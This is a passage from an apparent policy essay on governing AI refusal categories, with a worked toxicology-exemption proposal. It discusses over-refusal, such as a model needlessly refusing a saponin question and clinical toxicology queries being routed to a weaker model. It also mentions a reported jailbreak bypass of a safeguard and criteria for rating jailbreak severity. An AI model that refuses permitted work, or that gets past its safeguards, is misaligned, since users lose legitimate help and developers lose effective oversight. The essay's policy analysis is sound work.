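This works less well in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often take the same steps, so wider exemptions there should depend on verified access. A developer may block some probably harmless requests on purpose as a safety margin, and exemptions can also use up that margin. In its account of the June episode, Anthropic said the reported bypass of Fable got no further than this margin and exposed only routine defensive work. A developer that exempts such requests should check how well its safeguards would then withstand a partial jailbreak.

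### Change logs and appeals

A public change log would take developers little work. Wassenaar publishes a summary with each new list, and OpenAI already logs changes to its framework. A log for refusal categories should give the date, the old and new scope, the reason for the change, and the estimated effect on false positives and false negatives. Anthropic's August announcement covered most of this, but not the effect on false negatives.

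Publishing some details would help evaders, and the Law Reform Institute had good reason to keep its tested categories secret. A developer can withhold test questions and exact boundaries and still tell users that a category exists. Anthropic at first did not tell users that it limited AI-development requests. Developers should adopt public logs and delay publishing a detail only when it would expose a weakness they haven't fixed.

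Appeals are harder to copy. The US departments can answer every argument in a few dozen comments on *Brucella*, but a large AI company may block far more requests than its staff could read. Detailed explanations would also help an attacker learn where the boundary between allowed and refused requests is. Fully reviewing each refusal would therefore be a poor use of time, especially when another model can answer the request straight away.

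A better system would group similar complaints and treat them as a proposal to change the refusal category. If several hospitals report that a model refuses questions about overdoses, the developer should review the category and publish its decision. Vetted users should get faster reviews, because they have given up some anonymity and may depend on the model for work. Anthropic's feedback button is a start, but users also need to know whether anyone acts on their reports.

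### Outside review and common categories

A developer has incentives to misjudge its own refusal categories. Most of the harm falls on the public when a model helps an attacker, while refusing too much hurts users and reduces the company's sales. Outside reviewers can check for both kinds of error, as SecureBio did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, and that the company's own conclusions about them relied largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to assess other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour. It did say that government researchers had tested Fable's safeguards in June and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers would learn more if the testers published their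 own findings, including failures.

Export law can hinder outside review. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that sharing some biological information with a foreign specialist, even one in San Francisco, can require a licence. Approval can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their tests within weeks, so they may exclude foreign experts or test less thoroughly. Commerce Department rules already allow some sharing with nationals of Australia Group countries, but State Department rules on military information are much stricter.

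Bloomfield and colleagues want an exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also think export law can usefully push companies to test their models, because a company might be liable for what a released model gives foreign users.

Outside review is worth adopting despite these problems. Reviewers should see the category's full rules, test both harmless and harmful requests, and publish overall error rates. The developer can keep the dangerous test questions private. It should also be able to act before the review is finished, because waiting would sacrifice the speed that makes refusals easier to revise than lists.

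Common categories would spare users from learning different rules for each company. They would also help when one developer's refusal achieves little because its competitors answer the same request. Anthropic has begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is close to u in the decision rule.

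A common category could also spread one company's mistake to all of them. When Claude refused to explain how saponin works, researchers could get an answer from another model and show that the refusal was unnecessary. If companies had to agree on every change, they would recreate the delays of the export-control regimes, while developers of open-weight models could stay out of the agreement. Companies would do better to share definitions, severity scales and tests while deciding for themselves what to block. For the most dangerous requests, such as help building known biological weapons, they could still agree on a minimum standard that any company could exceed.

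### A worked proposal

Fable's safeguards still send toxicology questions to Opus 5, as Anthropic said they would when it narrowed the biology category in August. The form below adapts the thirteen sections of Wassenaar's form to show how someone at a developer might propose exempting clinical toxicology questions. The proposal is invented, and a real one would need evidence for each answer.

| Section | Entry |
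|---|---|
| Submitted by | Clinical safety team |
| Title | Questions about treating poisoning and overdose |
| Current text | All toxicology questions go to the fallback model |
| Proposed text | As now, except for recognising, treating and preventing poisoning. The exception does not cover making, purifying, stabilising or spreading a toxin, or avoiding its detection |
| Background | Doctors and worried parents get a weaker answer when they may need the best one |
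| Technical justification | Advice on symptoms, antidotes and monitoring gives little help with making a weapon |
| Major or key element | No. Production and delivery matter more to an attacker, and both stay blocked |
| Availability elsewhere | Textbooks, poison centres and the fallback model |
| Controllability | The classifier must separate treatment from production in a set of paired test questions |
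| Covered by another category? | Yes. The rules on self-harm, violence and chemical weapons still apply |
| Consequential changes | Update the classifier's training data and the public help page |
| Proposed review date | After 90 days, or at once if a serious bypass appears |
| Other information | Expected benefit to patients, both error rates, and a plan for restoring the block |

The question in the last row, about the effect on legitimate users, comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Without it, a reviewer would see the security case but have no estimate of B.

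The hardest part of the proposal is setting the boundary of the toxicology category. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is dangerous, and so may someone planning to poison a relative. The rules on violence and self-harm should cover such a request, because the main concern is not the catastrophic harm that justifies the biology category. If the developer also applied the toxicology category, it would keep blocking emergency doctors because of a risk it was not designed to address.

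The proposal should pass if the classifier can reliably distinguish questions about treatment from questions about production. If tests showed that the classifier often let through questions about purifying toxins, the developer could first release the exception to verified hospitals. It could also allow a short list of clearly clinical topics for everyone, such as paracetamol overdose and snakebite, and add others as test results improve.
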